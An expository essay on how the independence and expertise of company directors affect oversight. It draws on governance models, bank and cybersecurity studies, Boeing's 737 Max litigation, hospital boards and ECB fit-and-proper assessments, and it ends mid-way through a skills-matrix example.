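Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, which appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007, modelled a single board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. The company has to choose one project, and finding the best one takes two kinds of knowledge. The chief executive always knows which group of projects is relevant. The directors can work out which project in a group is best, but they have time to investigate only one group, so their expertise is useless if they do not know which group matters. The model then has four steps:

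1. Shareholders elect a board with some degree of independence, *I*, between 0 and 1.
2. The chief executive decides whether to tell the board which projects are relevant.
3. The board investigates and chooses how hard to monitor.
4. The harder the board monitors, the more likely it is to take control and pick the project itself. Otherwise it gives advice and the chief executive picks.

The chief executive wants a slightly different project from the one best for shareholders, and loses benefits worth *b* (authority, reputation, the pleasure of being in charge) if the board takes control. Monitoring is a burden for directors, and Adams and Ferreira assume that it is less of a burden for independent directors.

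Shareholders lose the square of the distance between the chosen project and the best one. Let *V*₀ be the chief executive's uncertainty about the best project without advice, measured as a variance, and *V* the smaller uncertainty that remains after advice. Some uncertainty always remains because the directors and the chief executive want different things. If directors named the best project exactly, the chief executive would choose something closer to a personal favourite. Directors would then be tempted to exaggerate in the other direction, and the chief executive would stop believing them. Directors can therefore credibly indicate only a range of projects.

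A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, worth *V*₀ − *V*. But an informed board has more to gain from taking control, so it monitors harder, and the chance of losing control rises by *I* × *V*. The chief executive shares the information only if

*V*₀ − *V* ≥ *I* × *V* × (*b* − *V*).

The last bracket is *b* − *V* rather than *b* because an informed board at least chooses well when it takes over. If *b* is greater than *V*, the most independent board that the chief executive will still confide in has

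*I* = (*V*₀ − *V*) ÷ [*V* × (*b* − *V*)].

*V*₀ is 1/12 on the model's scale. If, for example, the chief executive's preferred project is 1/24 away from the shareholders' and *b* is 10, advice reduces the uncertainty to 1/72, and the limit is about 0.5. The chief executive will then tell everything to a board that is half independent, but nothing to one that is fully independent.

| | Half-independent board, informed | Fully independent board, uninformed |
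|---|---|---|
| Chance that the board takes control | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Average loss to shareholders | 0.016 | 0.085 |

The friendlier board takes control more often, because it knows enough to make the effort worthwhile. (Both chances are tiny because monitoring is expensive on the model's scale.)

The comparison changes if directors can find out which projects matter without the chief executive's help. In this example, shareholders would prefer full independence only if directors could do so at least 99.8% of the time. The threshold is this high partly because even an informed, fully independent board would rarely take control. If monitoring were easy enough that such a board always took control, the threshold would fall to about 82%.

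The best choice of board also depends on *b*, how much the chief executive values control. If *b* is low, the chief executive confides even in a fully independent board, so shareholders should elect one. As *b* rises, they do better with a friendlier board. If *b* is very high, a board friendly enough for the chief executive to confide in would hardly monitor. Shareholders may then prefer full independence and accept that the board will know less, provided it has a reasonable chance of learning the facts elsewhere.

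### What the model assumes

Adams and Ferreira assume that directors cannot punish a chief executive for withholding information, because part-time directors may not know what to ask for. This assumption is less likely to hold when an expert director can tell what is missing from the board's papers.

The model also assumes that shareholders choose the directors, though Adams and Ferreira accept that shareholders may have little control over this in practice. A chief executive who can influence the choice would also want a friendly board, but for worse reasons than shareholders would, and could use the model as an excuse.

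The trade-off arises when the same board both advises and monitors the chief executive. In countries with two boards, the chief executive can take advice from one without giving the other information to use in monitoring, and Adams and Ferreira conclude that more independence need not hurt shareholders there. They suggest that an audit committee can partly separate the two jobs within a single board. But *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* suggests that independent directors who spend more time in committees without executives may have fewer opportunities to question them.

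Expertise is not always an advantage in this framework either. *When Are Uninformed Boards Preferable?* (Isaka, 2016) extends the model to compare boards that bring their own knowledge with boards that consider only what insiders already know.

### When insiders should control decisions

Harris and Raviv (2008), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, showed that shareholders are sometimes better off when insiders, rather than outsiders, control the board. In their model, the right size for a project depends on some facts that only insiders know and others that outsiders can learn with effort. Insiders want the project to be larger than is best for shareholders. Whoever controls the board can choose the size or let the other side choose it.

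In a simplified version of the model, neither side tells the other anything. Suppose that ignoring the insiders' knowledge causes a loss of 9, ignoring the outsiders' knowledge causes a loss of 3, and the insiders' bias causes a loss of 4. The total loss would be 9 if outsiders decided and 7 if insiders did, so insiders should decide. If the bias caused a loss of 7 instead, the total under insiders would rise to 10, and outsiders should decide. In the full model, each side shares some of what it knows, but not all of it.

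Control also affects how hard outsiders work. In a 2005 draft, Harris and Raviv give the example of a finance professor who understands investment decisions in general but has to study the company before that knowledge is useful. Insiders in control will not hand a decision to outsiders who have not done this work, which can give outsiders a stronger reason to do it. Adding outsiders weakens that reason, because each can leave the work to the others.

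In both models, a better board is one that gains more for shareholders, so neither shows that friendlier boards are better at limiting harm to depositors or the public.

### Companies that outsiders find hard to understand

If the models are right, independent directors should be most useful where facts about the company are easy to obtain. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) tested this using US rule changes between 1999 and 2003, which required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors and later required most boards to have an independent majority. The study compared companies that did not yet comply in 2000 with companies that did, and followed both groups to 2005. This design reduces the selection problem because the rules forced the first group to change.

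They could not observe what directors knew, so they measured how well stock analysts understood each company. The law professor Frederick Tung describes the method in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (2011). A company had high information costs if:

- few analysts published forecasts of its earnings,
- their forecasts differed widely, or
- their average forecast turned out to be far from the actual earnings.

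Duchin and colleagues ranked the companies on each measure and averaged the three rankings into an index. They estimated the effect of raising the share of independent directors by 10 percentage points, which on a board of ten means replacing one insider.

| | Quarter of companies with the lowest information costs | Quarter with the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3 points higher | 1.7 points lower |
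| Tobin's Q (market value relative to the value of assets) | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual share return | 3.8 points higher | 2.4 points lower |

Across all companies, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, leaving no significant effect. This may explain why earlier studies of board independence had found little effect.

The direction of these results fits the models, but their size is hard to believe, since they imply that replacing one insider on a board of ten would reduce a company's Q by almost a sixth. Tung also points out that directors see much more than analysts do, so a company that is opaque to the market can still be open with its board. Managers also influence the measure, since they decide how much guidance to give analysts.

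Companies seemed to take little account of information costs when they chose directors. The share of independent directors was only about 2.7 percentage points lower at companies with the highest information costs than at those with the lowest. In *Changes in Corporate Governance*, a later study of the same reforms, Tosun found that companies forced to add independent directors had lower returns on assets and slower sales growth afterwards, a less favourable average result than Duchin and colleagues found.

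Duchin and colleagues also found no significant effect of directors' expertise on performance. Tung takes this as a sign that independent directors matter more as monitors than as advisers. However, the test covered financial expertise, university posts, and jobs as executives or consultants elsewhere, but not knowledge of the company's own industry, which is the kind most likely to reduce directors' dependence on the chief executive.

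### Independent directors who know the industry

A retired airline executive on another airline's board already knows how maintenance schedules work and what a delayed inspection might mean. Such a director could be independent and still need less explanation from managers.

Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, found several signs that independent directors with industry experience monitor better. Companies manipulated their earnings less when the audit committee included such directors. Chief executives received less excess pay when more such directors sat on the pay committee. When more of them sat on the full board, chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs after poor performance, and acquisitions outside the company's main business earned better returns.

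*Does Independent Industry Expertise Improve Board Effectiveness?*, a study of when banks replace their chief executives, argues that industry expertise makes information easier for independent directors to obtain and understand. It describes this view as consistent with research by Dass and co-authors (2014) on directors from related industries, such as those of a company's suppliers or customers.

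Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach point out in a survey that the selection problem affects many studies of boards. Here, a company that wants strict oversight may both recruit industry veterans and dismiss weak chief executives more readily. Unlike the companies in the study by Duchin and colleagues, these companies did not have to change their boards.

Knowing the industry can also bring a director closer to the people who run the company. Hwang and Kim, whose 2009 study Tung reviews, examined the boards of the 100 largest US companies from 1996 to 2005. They looked for five things a director might share with the chief executive:

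- attendance at the same university at about the same time,
- military service,
- region of birth,
- academic discipline,
- industry.

A director counted as socially dependent if he or she had at least two such links. Boards with a formally independent majority paid chief executives about as much as other boards. Boards where most directors were both formally and socially independent paid them $3.3 million less, when average pay was $12.8 million. Socially dependent boards were also less likely to replace the chief executive. The extra pay was associated with worse company performance later, which suggests it was not a reward for running a more difficult business.

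An engineer who has spent a career in the same industry as an engineer chief executive would already have two links to that person, industry and discipline. Many technical experts would therefore count as socially dependent on a chief executive from their own field. Wang and colleagues found that industry experts on pay committees were associated with lower excess pay, which suggests that a shared industry need not make directors lenient by itself. Neither study tested how such directors respond to a dangerous product or an excessive loan limit.

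Stock exchange rules are not designed to exclude these weaker links. Tung doubts that any workable definition could exclude them, and suggests leaving some cases to judges. In a shareholder lawsuit against the software company Oracle, the board appointed a committee of two Stanford professors to decide whether the case should continue. The defendants included another Stanford professor, who had taught one of the two, and directors who had given the university millions of dollars. A Delaware judge refused to treat the committee as independent, although its members could have qualified as independent directors under some stock exchange rules.

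### Experts with another employer

A director's current job can create a stronger conflict of interest than a shared background does. Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008) studied bankers on the boards of companies outside banking. After commercial bankers joined, companies raised more outside finance, but the extra money went to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities. Investment bankers on the board were associated with larger bond issues and worse acquisitions.

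Both patterns are consistent with the bankers' employers having benefited. A commercial bank wants borrowers who will repay, whether or not they have a good use for the money. An investment bank earns fees when a deal goes through, even if the buyer pays too much. The bankers evidently influenced the companies, but a board that appointed a banker for financial advice might have received advice that suited the bank. A lender on the board could still restrain some kinds of risk, since lenders lose money when borrowers fail.

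Banks face a similar trade-off when their customers sit on the board. *Corporate Performance, Board Structure, and Their Determinants in the Banking Industry* (Adams and Mehran, 2008) notes that bank directors often represent some of the bank's best customers. They may know the local economy well, but they probably should not count as independent, in which case US rules keep them off the audit committee. A bank that needs more independent directors must replace them or enlarge its board. Few outside directors are former bankers, so the replacements may know less about banking.

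### Independence at banks

Adams and Mehran studied 35 large US bank holding companies over the 34 years ending in 1999. They found no relationship between the share of independent directors and Tobin's Q. Banks with larger boards had a higher Tobin's Q, contrary to earlier findings in other industries.

One possible reason is that some of the added directors knew the business from the inside. Directors of a holding company often sit on the boards of the banks it owns. When a group became more complex, its value improved if more of its directors also served at subsidiaries. Adams and Mehran compared each bank with itself over time, but they do not claim to have shown that board size caused the higher values. Their data also end before the 2007–2009 crisis and measure value to shareholders, so they provide little evidence about dangerous risks.

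Evidence from the crisis is mixed. Minton and colleagues linked independent directors to less volatile shares, but *Governance and the Financial Crisis* (Adams, 2009) found that banks that received bailout money had more independent boards than other banks. This does not necessarily count against independence, because a bailout is an ambiguous sign of a bank's health.

The bailouts also allowed researchers to study directors whom a bank's managers had not chosen. The US Treasury put money into 707 banks, mostly in exchange for preferred shares that paid a quarterly dividend. If a bank missed six payments, the Treasury could appoint up to two voting directors. *The Carrot and the Stick* (Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues, 2021) found that banks tried hard to avoid reaching that point. Among banks that had missed one to three payments, the number missed rose by an average of 0.77 to 0.80 in the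 next quarter. Among those that had missed five, it rose by only 0.42. Once a bank had missed six and the Treasury could already appoint directors, the figure returned to 0.77.

Of the banks in the programme, 162 became eligible for a Treasury director, and 16 received at least one. Compared with similar banks in the programme, these 16 became more profitable, had a smaller share of bad loans, manipulated their earnings less, paid their chief executives less and had better share performance. The two groups had followed similar trends before the appointments, which makes it less likely that the Treasury had picked banks that were already recovering. Still, 16 is a small number, and the Treasury tended to choose larger banks.

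The banks' efforts to avoid Treasury directors support Adams and Ferreira's assumption that chief executives dislike losing control. The improvements afterwards suggest that outsiders can be effective even when managers do not want them. This fits the model if the new directors could learn enough from loan records, supervisors or other board members. These banks may also have needed monitoring more than advice. The Treasury vetted candidates it found through executive search firms, so the directors' skills may have mattered as much as their independence.

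Citigroup changed its board under a separate agreement with the Treasury in 2009. Of six new directors, three had worked in government or bank supervision, and another, Michael O'Neill, was a former bank chief executive. O'Neill later became chairman and in October 2012 told the chief executive, Vikram Pandit, that the board had lost confidence in him. Pandit resigned the next day. After that, the number of banks eligible for Treasury directors under the bailout programme began to fall, and banks left the programme faster, apparently because their chief executives took the threat of such directors more seriously. O'Neill had been a leading candidate for Pandit's job in 2007, so it is hard to tell how much his banking knowledge, his independence or the old rivalry contributed to Pandit's departure.

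## Technology and safety experts on boards outside finance

Bank losses and accounting errors leave financial records that researchers can compare with directors' backgrounds. Outside finance, poor oversight may lead to stolen customer data, an air crash or avoidable hospital deaths. Most hospital studies link doctors in leadership with better care. Research on cybersecurity has produced weaker and sometimes contradictory results, partly because researchers cannot count attacks that companies never detected.

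### Technology committees and data breaches

Some boards have a technology committee, which oversees the company's computer systems and often their security. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs and colleagues, 2016) found that US companies with such a committee were more likely to report a breach than companies without one. The difference came mostly from new committees and shrank as committees became more established. When outsiders broke into a company's systems, its share price fell less if it had a technology committee.

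Committees are unlikely to cause break-ins, but they may help companies notice them. A company can report only the breaches it discovers, so

reported breaches = actual breaches × share discovered.

A company can report more breaches even as it becomes safer. Suppose it suffers ten breaches in a year and discovers 40% of them. It then adds a director who understands security, and the next year it suffers eight and discovers 75%. Reported breaches rise from four to six, although actual breaches have fallen.

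Cyberattacks also lead companies to change their boards. According to the American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance*, companies that have suffered breaches are more likely to write IT oversight into their audit committees' charters. Similarly, Gandal, Moore and colleagues note that companies that invest more in security precautions often appear to suffer more attacks, because many invest after an attack.

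In the doctoral dissertation *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, Frank tried to distinguish the effect of boards' expertise on breaches from companies' reactions to breaches. The data cover 70,606 annual observations of companies from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches. In a simple comparison, more breaches were associated with most of the features Frank tested, including technology committees and directors with backgrounds in technology, cybersecurity or consulting. When Frank compared each company with itself over time, cybersecurity committees were associated with fewer breaches.

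Timing could still explain this result. Breaches are rare, so a company that has just had one will probably report fewer the next year whatever it does. If it forms a committee in between, the committee will appear to have helped.

An instrumental variable can address the timing problem if it gives companies a reason to act that is unrelated to past attacks. Gandal and colleagues surveyed Israeli companies and used their answers about a cybersecurity directive as the instrument. Researchers could separate prevention from detection by comparing types of attack. Ransomware locks a company's files and demands payment, so victims almost always notice it. An expert who prevents attacks should reduce ransomware incidents, while one who only improves detection should leave them unchanged and increase the number of quieter intrusions detected.

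### Directors with IT degrees

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* (2025), a working paper, examines types of cyberattack separately. It covers 3,811 US companies from 2010 to 2021 and counts directors as IT experts if they have an IT-related degree. This definition excludes a former head of computer security without such a degree but includes someone who studied computing decades ago and never used it.

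The researchers conclude that companies with more IT experts on their boards suffer fewer cyberattacks. However, they found no significant relationship between board IT expertise and either the total number of breaches or the number involving malware. Malware includes ransomware, so this category probably depends least on detection. Companies with more experts on their boards did have fewer phishing attacks (which trick employees into revealing information), fewer attacks through misconfigured systems and fewer cases of unauthorised access.

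Those three results rest on very few cases, because IT experts made up only 0.1% of directors. If boards with an expert typically had one among ten members, about 220 of the 22,106 annual observations involved an expert. At the sample's average rates, a group of that size would be expected to have about two attacks of the three kinds combined, and roughly one time in seven it would have none, even if the experts made no difference.

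The estimates also seem too large. The researchers report that one standard deviation more expertise, which is only one percentage point of the board, was associated with 6% fewer phishing attacks and 7.5% fewer cases of unauthorised access. One director is ten percentage points of a board of ten, so adding one expert would, on the same estimates, cut phishing by 60% and unauthorised access by 75%.

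The paper also links IT experts to less severe breaches, measured by the number of records lost. Companies with no breach count as having lost none, so the measure falls when breaches become rarer, even if each breach loses as many records as before. The measure therefore cannot show that experts help a company contain an attack once it has started.

To address the selection problem, the researchers used the number of IT-expert directors in a company's home state after the state passed a law requiring companies to disclose breaches. Nearly every state had such a law by 2010, when the data begin, so the laws added little variation. States with many IT-expert directors probably also have more technology companies, which may attract different attacks.

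Companies that suffered breaches tended to add IT experts over the next one to three years. This supports the view that simple comparisons make expertise look worse than it is.

Expertise may matter more among executives than among directors. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* found that companies whose chief executives had IT expertise reported fewer breaches between 2005 and 2017. Directors have to persuade someone else to change budgets and staff, which a chief executive can do directly. Company size may matter too. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (2026) notes that large companies have more resources for security but also more bureaucracy and resistance to change.

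### What directors without expertise ask

Interviews show more clearly than breach counts what an expert does differently. *Inexpert Supervision* (2025) draws on interviews with 20 directors, with and without cybersecurity expertise, and with 18 security executives and consultants who work with boards. Directors without the expertise took the risk seriously and followed recommended practices, such as hearing regular reports from the chief information security officer, but the researchers judged most of this oversight to be symbolic.

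Directors without security expertise often asked "How are we doing?" or, after an attack on another company made the news, whether the same could happen to theirs. Such questions are easy to answer reassuringly. Some boards also relied on the security officer to teach them about security and how to oversee it, so the person they were supervising helped decide what they would look at and how they would measure success.

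Non-expert directors were less likely to see self-serving reports as an important problem than expert directors, consultants and even security officers themselves, who widely considered them one. The non-experts also thought general business experience was enough, which helps to explain why boards had not recruited specialists. In a random sample of 1,000 US companies, fewer than 15% disclosed having a director with cybersecurity experience, while all 1,000 disclosed having a financial expert.

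These interviews support the argument that expertise helps directors notice and interpret risks. But people with cybersecurity expertise have an interest in saying that boards need more of it, and the researchers did not test whether companies with expert directors had fewer breaches. A board might ask excellent questions and still lack the money or will to fix the problems it finds.

Creating a technology committee does not by itself give a board technology expertise. Harvard Business Review (2026) cites a study of 239 directors on cybersecurity committees, only one of whom had any formal education in the subject. Formal education is a strict test of expertise, but the figure suggests that studies of technology committees may reveal little about technology experts.

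### The SEC's abandoned disclosure rule

In March 2022, the SEC proposed that listed companies disclose whether any directors had cybersecurity expertise. According to the legal news service JD Supra, a company with such a director would have had to name the director and fully describe the expertise. The proposal was milder than section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act because a company without an expert would not have had to explain why. Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Declines to Require Identification of Cybersecurity Expertise on Board* noted that the proposal also did not define cybersecurity expertise.

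The SEC dropped the requirement from its final rule in July 2023. It had concluded that effective security processes are designed and run mostly by managers. Directors with "broad-based skills in risk management and strategy" often oversee that work effectively without specific expertise, the SEC said, as quoted in IR Magazine. According to JD Supra, the SEC also reasoned that investors could make sound decisions from the other disclosures the rule requires, which describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risk and how managers handle it.

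Inside Cybersecurity reported that the National Association of Corporate Directors had called influencing who sits on a board in this way "regulatory overreach." The association preferred disclosure of managers' expertise. SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw supported the final rule but urged the agency to keep considering whether companies should disclose cyber experts on their boards, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Final Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements for Public Issuers*.

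The interviews in *Inexpert Supervision*, published two years later, cast doubt on the SEC's claim that directors with general skills are often effective. But it is still unclear whether expert directors prevent breaches. The proposed disclosure might have made this easier to study, but an undefined label would also have encouraged companies to exaggerate their directors' expertise, much as some companies relabelled existing directors as financial experts after section 407.

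In 2023, New York's financial regulator required the boards of the companies it supervises to understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, but did not require any one director to be an expert.

### The 10.9-point advantage of "AI-savvy" boards

A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology appears to show that companies benefit financially from directors with technology expertise. Axios reported that companies whose directors understand AI had a return on equity (annual profit divided by shareholders' equity) 10.9 percentage points above that of their peers, and called such a board a major competitive advantage.

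Woerner and colleagues (2025), in *Digitally Savvy Boards*, searched the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 listed US companies with revenue above $1 billion. They looked for 162 words connected with newer technologies, including AI. They counted a board as digitally and AI savvy if at least three of its directors' biographies matched, and 26% of boards qualified.

| | Savvy boards (26%) | Other boards (74%) |
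|---|---|---|
| Return on equity, compared with industry average | 10.9 points higher | 3.8 points lower |
| Stock market value, compared with industry average | $15.5 billion higher | $5.4 billion lower |

The industry average used in the comparison includes the savvy companies, so the gap between them and the other companies is 14.7 points, larger than Axios suggested.

The companies with savvy boards were also much larger, as the second row shows. Large companies tend to have large boards, which are more likely to include at least three qualifying directors by chance. If each director had a 20% chance of qualifying, 20% of eight-member boards would count as savvy, compared with 44% of twelve-member boards. Profitable companies can also attract sought-after directors and afford early investments in AI. The published comparison adjusts for industry but not for size, debt or earlier profits,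 and it does not follow companies before and after they recruited qualifying directors.

The choice of keywords also affects the results. In 2019, the same research group used 275 different keywords, classed 24% of boards as digitally savvy and found that their companies performed about 30% better than others. When the group repeated that search in 2024, it classed 72% of boards as digitally savvy and found no significant link with performance. The advantage reappeared only after the researchers updated the keywords.

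Woerner and colleagues take this to mean that the old skills had become standard and that boards need to keep up with new technology. They may be right, but successful companies may also be quicker to mention fashionable technologies in their directors' biographies. If so, each new list of words would identify companies that were already doing well.

Even if savvy directors did raise returns, this would not show that they controlled risk better. Suppose a company has equity of 50 and makes an annual profit of 10, a return of 20%. If it borrows 25 at 4% interest to buy back its own shares, its profit falls to 9 and its equity to 25. Its return on equity rises to 36%, but it has more debt and less capital to absorb losses. The study did not measure breaches, accidents or losses from AI. Savvy boards were more likely to have a cybersecurity committee, which indicates that they paid attention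 to the risk but not that they reduced it.

### Boeing before and after the 737 Max crashes

Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf (a derivative lawsuit), accusing the board of failing in its legal duty to monitor safety.

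A Delaware judge allowed the main claim to proceed in September 2021. The judge had to assume at that stage that the shareholders' allegations were true, but the allegations drew heavily on the board's own records. No committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and the full board did not regularly discuss it. The audit committee concentrated on financial risks. The board had not set up a process requiring managers to report on safety, so they did so when they chose to.

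Boeing's board included people who knew the aircraft industry. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and chairman, was an aerospace engineer. David Calhoun, a director since 2009 according to Fox Business' *Boeing shareholders reach settlement in 737 MAX board oversight suit*, had previously run General Electric's aircraft-engine business. A lack of aviation knowledge is therefore at most part of the explanation. A safety engineer on the board might have asked what would happen if a sensor failed, but only after learning that the software existed.

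ISS reported that Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. Boeing had one year to elect an additional director with expertise in aviation or aerospace, engineering, or product-safety oversight, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing directors agree to $237.5 million settlement over 737 MAX safety*. *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the shareholders, states that Boeing also agreed to have at least three directors with relevant knowledge, to separate the roles of chief executive and chairman in its bylaws, and to create a five-year programme through which employees could raise safety concerns with an ombudsperson.

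The requirement for the new director was so broad that an aerospace executive who had spent a career in sales could arguably meet it without any experience of preventing accidents. Boeing had also begun to change its board before the settlement. In 2021 it elected a former head of General Electric's aviation business and a former airline pilot, and in 2022 it added a former senior executive of an aerospace supplier.

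On January 5, 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused door opening) came off a nearly new 737 Max 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon, killing nobody. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Factory workers had opened the panel so that others could repair some rivets, and nobody had recorded the work. In 2025 the investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its factory staff.

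The accident shows that more aviation experience on the board, together with the other reforms, had not been enough to make Boeing's factories safe. The new directors may still have helped prevent other failures, and they had served for less than three years. The accident was also a manufacturing failure, whereas the earlier crashes involved the aircraft's design.

No director could have spotted the four missing bolts, but investigators found that the procedure for removing parts had been deficient for years. A director with experience of factory safety could have asked how often workers removed parts without recording it and whether internal audits kept finding the same problem. A fair judgment of the directors would depend on whether they asked for this information, whether managers gave it to them, and what the directors did next.

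### Doctors on hospital boards

Hospitals are easier to study because there are many of them and regulators publish measures of their care. Bai and Krishnan (2015), in *Do Hospitals Without Physicians on the Board Deliver Lower Quality of Care?*, studied nonprofit hospitals in California. Those with no physician on the board scored between 3 and 5 percentage points lower on three of four quality measures.

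The difference is meaningful, but the selection problem could explain some of it. A hospital that values its doctors' opinions may both invite them onto the board and listen to them on the wards. Adding a physician to the board of a hospital that ignores its doctors might achieve much less.

Research on England's National Health Service (NHS) has also linked clinicians on hospital boards to better performance. Veronesi and colleagues (2013) compared hospital boards' membership with a regulator's ratings of service quality, and used separate data on patients' health. The review *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?* lists this study among those that found higher performance, along with a later one that linked clinicians on the board to better patient experience. NHS hospital boards must include a doctor and a nurse among their executives,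 so these studies mostly compare boards with more and fewer clinicians. They provide little evidence about independent directors.

*How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?* describes what clinicians contributed to the boards of 15 English healthcare organisations. The boards best at improving quality had at least three clinicians. Researchers observing their meetings saw the medical and nursing directors speak confidently, explain why a trend had changed, and connect figures on staffing with patients' experience. They also told the board what they had seen on the wards, which gave the other directors information that had not passed through several layers of managers.

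Clinicians on the boards that were worst at improving quality contributed little and spoke only on a few items within their own field. Counting the doctors on each board would not reveal this difference in participation. Some of it may come from the boards rather than the clinicians, since people speak up more readily when others listen.

The wider literature on clinical leaders is favourable but less specific to boards, because many of the studies concern chief executives and other managers. *Clinical leadership and hospital performance*, a 2016 review, found that all but one of the studies it covered linked clinicians in leadership roles with better care. The review of medical and non-medical leaders also lists one study that found no difference in mortality or patient experience, and another that found better patient outcomes but weaker finances in medically led hospitals.

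One might expect that last combination from people trained to put patients first. A bank director may use expertise to take more risk on shareholders' behalf, whereas a doctor on the board of a nonprofit hospital has no shareholders and has a professional duty to the people whom poor care would harm. This may help explain why expertise has had more consistently favourable results in hospitals than in banks.

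Doctors on hospital boards can face conflicts of interest. *Addressing the consequences of the corporatization of reproductive medicine* points out that a practising doctor's obligations to patients may clash with a director's obligations to the company. A doctor who works at the hospital may also want more money for their own department. The paper notes that some writers consider the evidence for having doctors on hospital boards mixed.

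Doctors remain a small minority on many hospital boards. The Lown Institute's *Priorities on the Board* describes a study of top-ranked US hospitals in which 44% of board members came from the financial sector and fewer than 15% were healthcare professionals.

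## How bank supervisors test directors' knowledge

Large banks in the euro area need their supervisor, the European Central Bank (ECB), to agree that a director knows enough, whereas hospitals and aircraft makers mostly decide this for themselves. The ECB has assessed bank directors since 2014. Its assessments can expose gaps in a board's knowledge, but they rely heavily on years of service as a sign of what a director knows, and there is little evidence on whether they have made banks safer.

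### One candidate's assessment

The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) explains the procedure, and the ECB's *Fit and proper* (2026), a July note to banks, still refers to it. The guide is not legally binding. It sets out how the ECB applies both the national laws that implement the EU's Capital Requirements Directive and the joint guidelines from the EU's banking and securities authorities.

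Suppose a large bank wants to appoint a candidate named Anna Weber as a non-executive director. She ran an airline's computer systems for six years, left that job last month and has never worked in finance.

The bank must first assess Weber itself. It then submits a questionnaire, a CV, criminal records, details of any relevant legal proceedings, and a list of Weber's other posts with the time the new one requires. It also explains what Weber would add to the board. The ECB judges the application on five criteria:

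- **Experience:** practical experience and theoretical knowledge, with higher demands at more complex banks.
- **Reputation:** criminal, regulatory and civil proceedings. A pending prosecution is relevant even though the candidate is presumed innocent.
- **Conflicts of interest and independence of mind:** personal, business, financial and political ties.
- **Time commitment:** whether Weber's other work leaves enough time, including in a crisis.
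- **Collective suitability:** whether the board as a whole has the knowledge its bank requires.

For experience, the ECB starts with thresholds. It normally presumes that a candidate who meets them has enough.

| Position | Experience that the ECB presumes to be sufficient |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | Ten years in banking or financial services, much of it in senior management |
| Other executive director | Five years in senior management in banking or financial services |
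| Non-executive chair | Ten years of relevant experience, much of it in senior management, and significant knowledge of banking or a similar field |
| Other non-executive director | Three years of relevant experience in high-level management, including theoretical knowledge of banking |

The experience must also be recent, which the ECB defines as no more than two years old. Weber has enough years in management, and the ECB interprets "relevant" more broadly for non-executives than for executives. But every director also needs basic knowledge of seven subjects: financial markets, regulation, strategic planning, risk management, accounting and auditing, assessing a bank's governance and controls, and interpreting its financial information. The ECB presumes that anyone with practical banking experience has this knowledge, but it does not presume this of Weber.

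Missing a threshold leads to a closer review rather than automatic rejection. The ECB can still approve Weber if the bank needs someone with IT experience, Weber and the bank commit to the necessary training, and Weber meets the other criteria.

The interview is the part of the ECB's assessment most like an exam. The panel can ask candidates what they see as the bank's main risks, or test whether they can interpret its financial information. But interviews are normally compulsory only for new chief executives and chairs at stand-alone banks and the top banks of groups. The ECB can choose to interview other candidates, for example if it has doubts about them.

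The ECB might approve Weber on condition that she completes a course in bank accounting and regulation within six months. It may impose a condition only if it could otherwise refuse the candidate and the shortcoming is easy to fix. Some conditions delay the appointment until the candidate meets them. Others let the candidate start, but the approval lapses if the candidate misses the deadline, and the ECB can then remove a director who refuses to leave. The ECB can also impose an obligation, such as monitoring how much time Weber gives the bank, but breaking an obligation does not automatically make a director unfit.

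If the ECB intends to reject Weber, it gives her and the bank at least two weeks to respond. If it approves her, the bank must immediately report any new fact that could materially affect her suitability.

### Changes under the revised directive

National law determines whether Weber can start before the ECB decides. Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes new guide to fit and proper assessment of bank managers* reported that eight countries required an application before the appointment and 13 allowed it afterwards.

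The revised Capital Requirements Directive, which applies from January 2026, narrows this difference for the most powerful positions. According to draft guidelines from the EU's securities and banking authorities (ESMA and EBA, 2026), large banks in countries that assess directors after appointment must now apply at least 30 working days before an executive director or board chair starts. If the supervisor has concerns, it opens an "enhanced dialogue" with the bank and can stop the person from taking up the post. This requirement would not apply to Weber, who is an ordinary non-executive.

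At large banks, supervisors must also assess the chief financial officer and the heads of internal control functions. Non-executives depend on reports from these officers. *Consultation Papers on the suitability package* (Bouzemarene and Steinbach-Shmeljov, 2026) gives the end of February 2027 as the target for the final guidelines. The 2021 guidelines remain in force until the new version takes effect.

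### When every director passes and the board does not

A bank can check its board's collective suitability with a skills matrix. The EU authorities provide a template, and the ECB considers its use good practice. Under the draft guidelines, enough directors must understand each subject for the board to discuss decisions about it. The authorities also added the EU AI Act's requirements to what a board needs to know about technology.

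A hypothetical bank lends, trades bonds and runs most of its business online. It scores its six non-executive directors from 1 (basic knowledge) to 3 (expert), and decides that a proper discussion needs at least two people who score 2 or more.

| Non-executive director | Lending | Trading | Accounting | Technology | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former head of a mortgage bank | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
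| Former business lender | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Former bond trader | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Former audit partner | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Banking lawyer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
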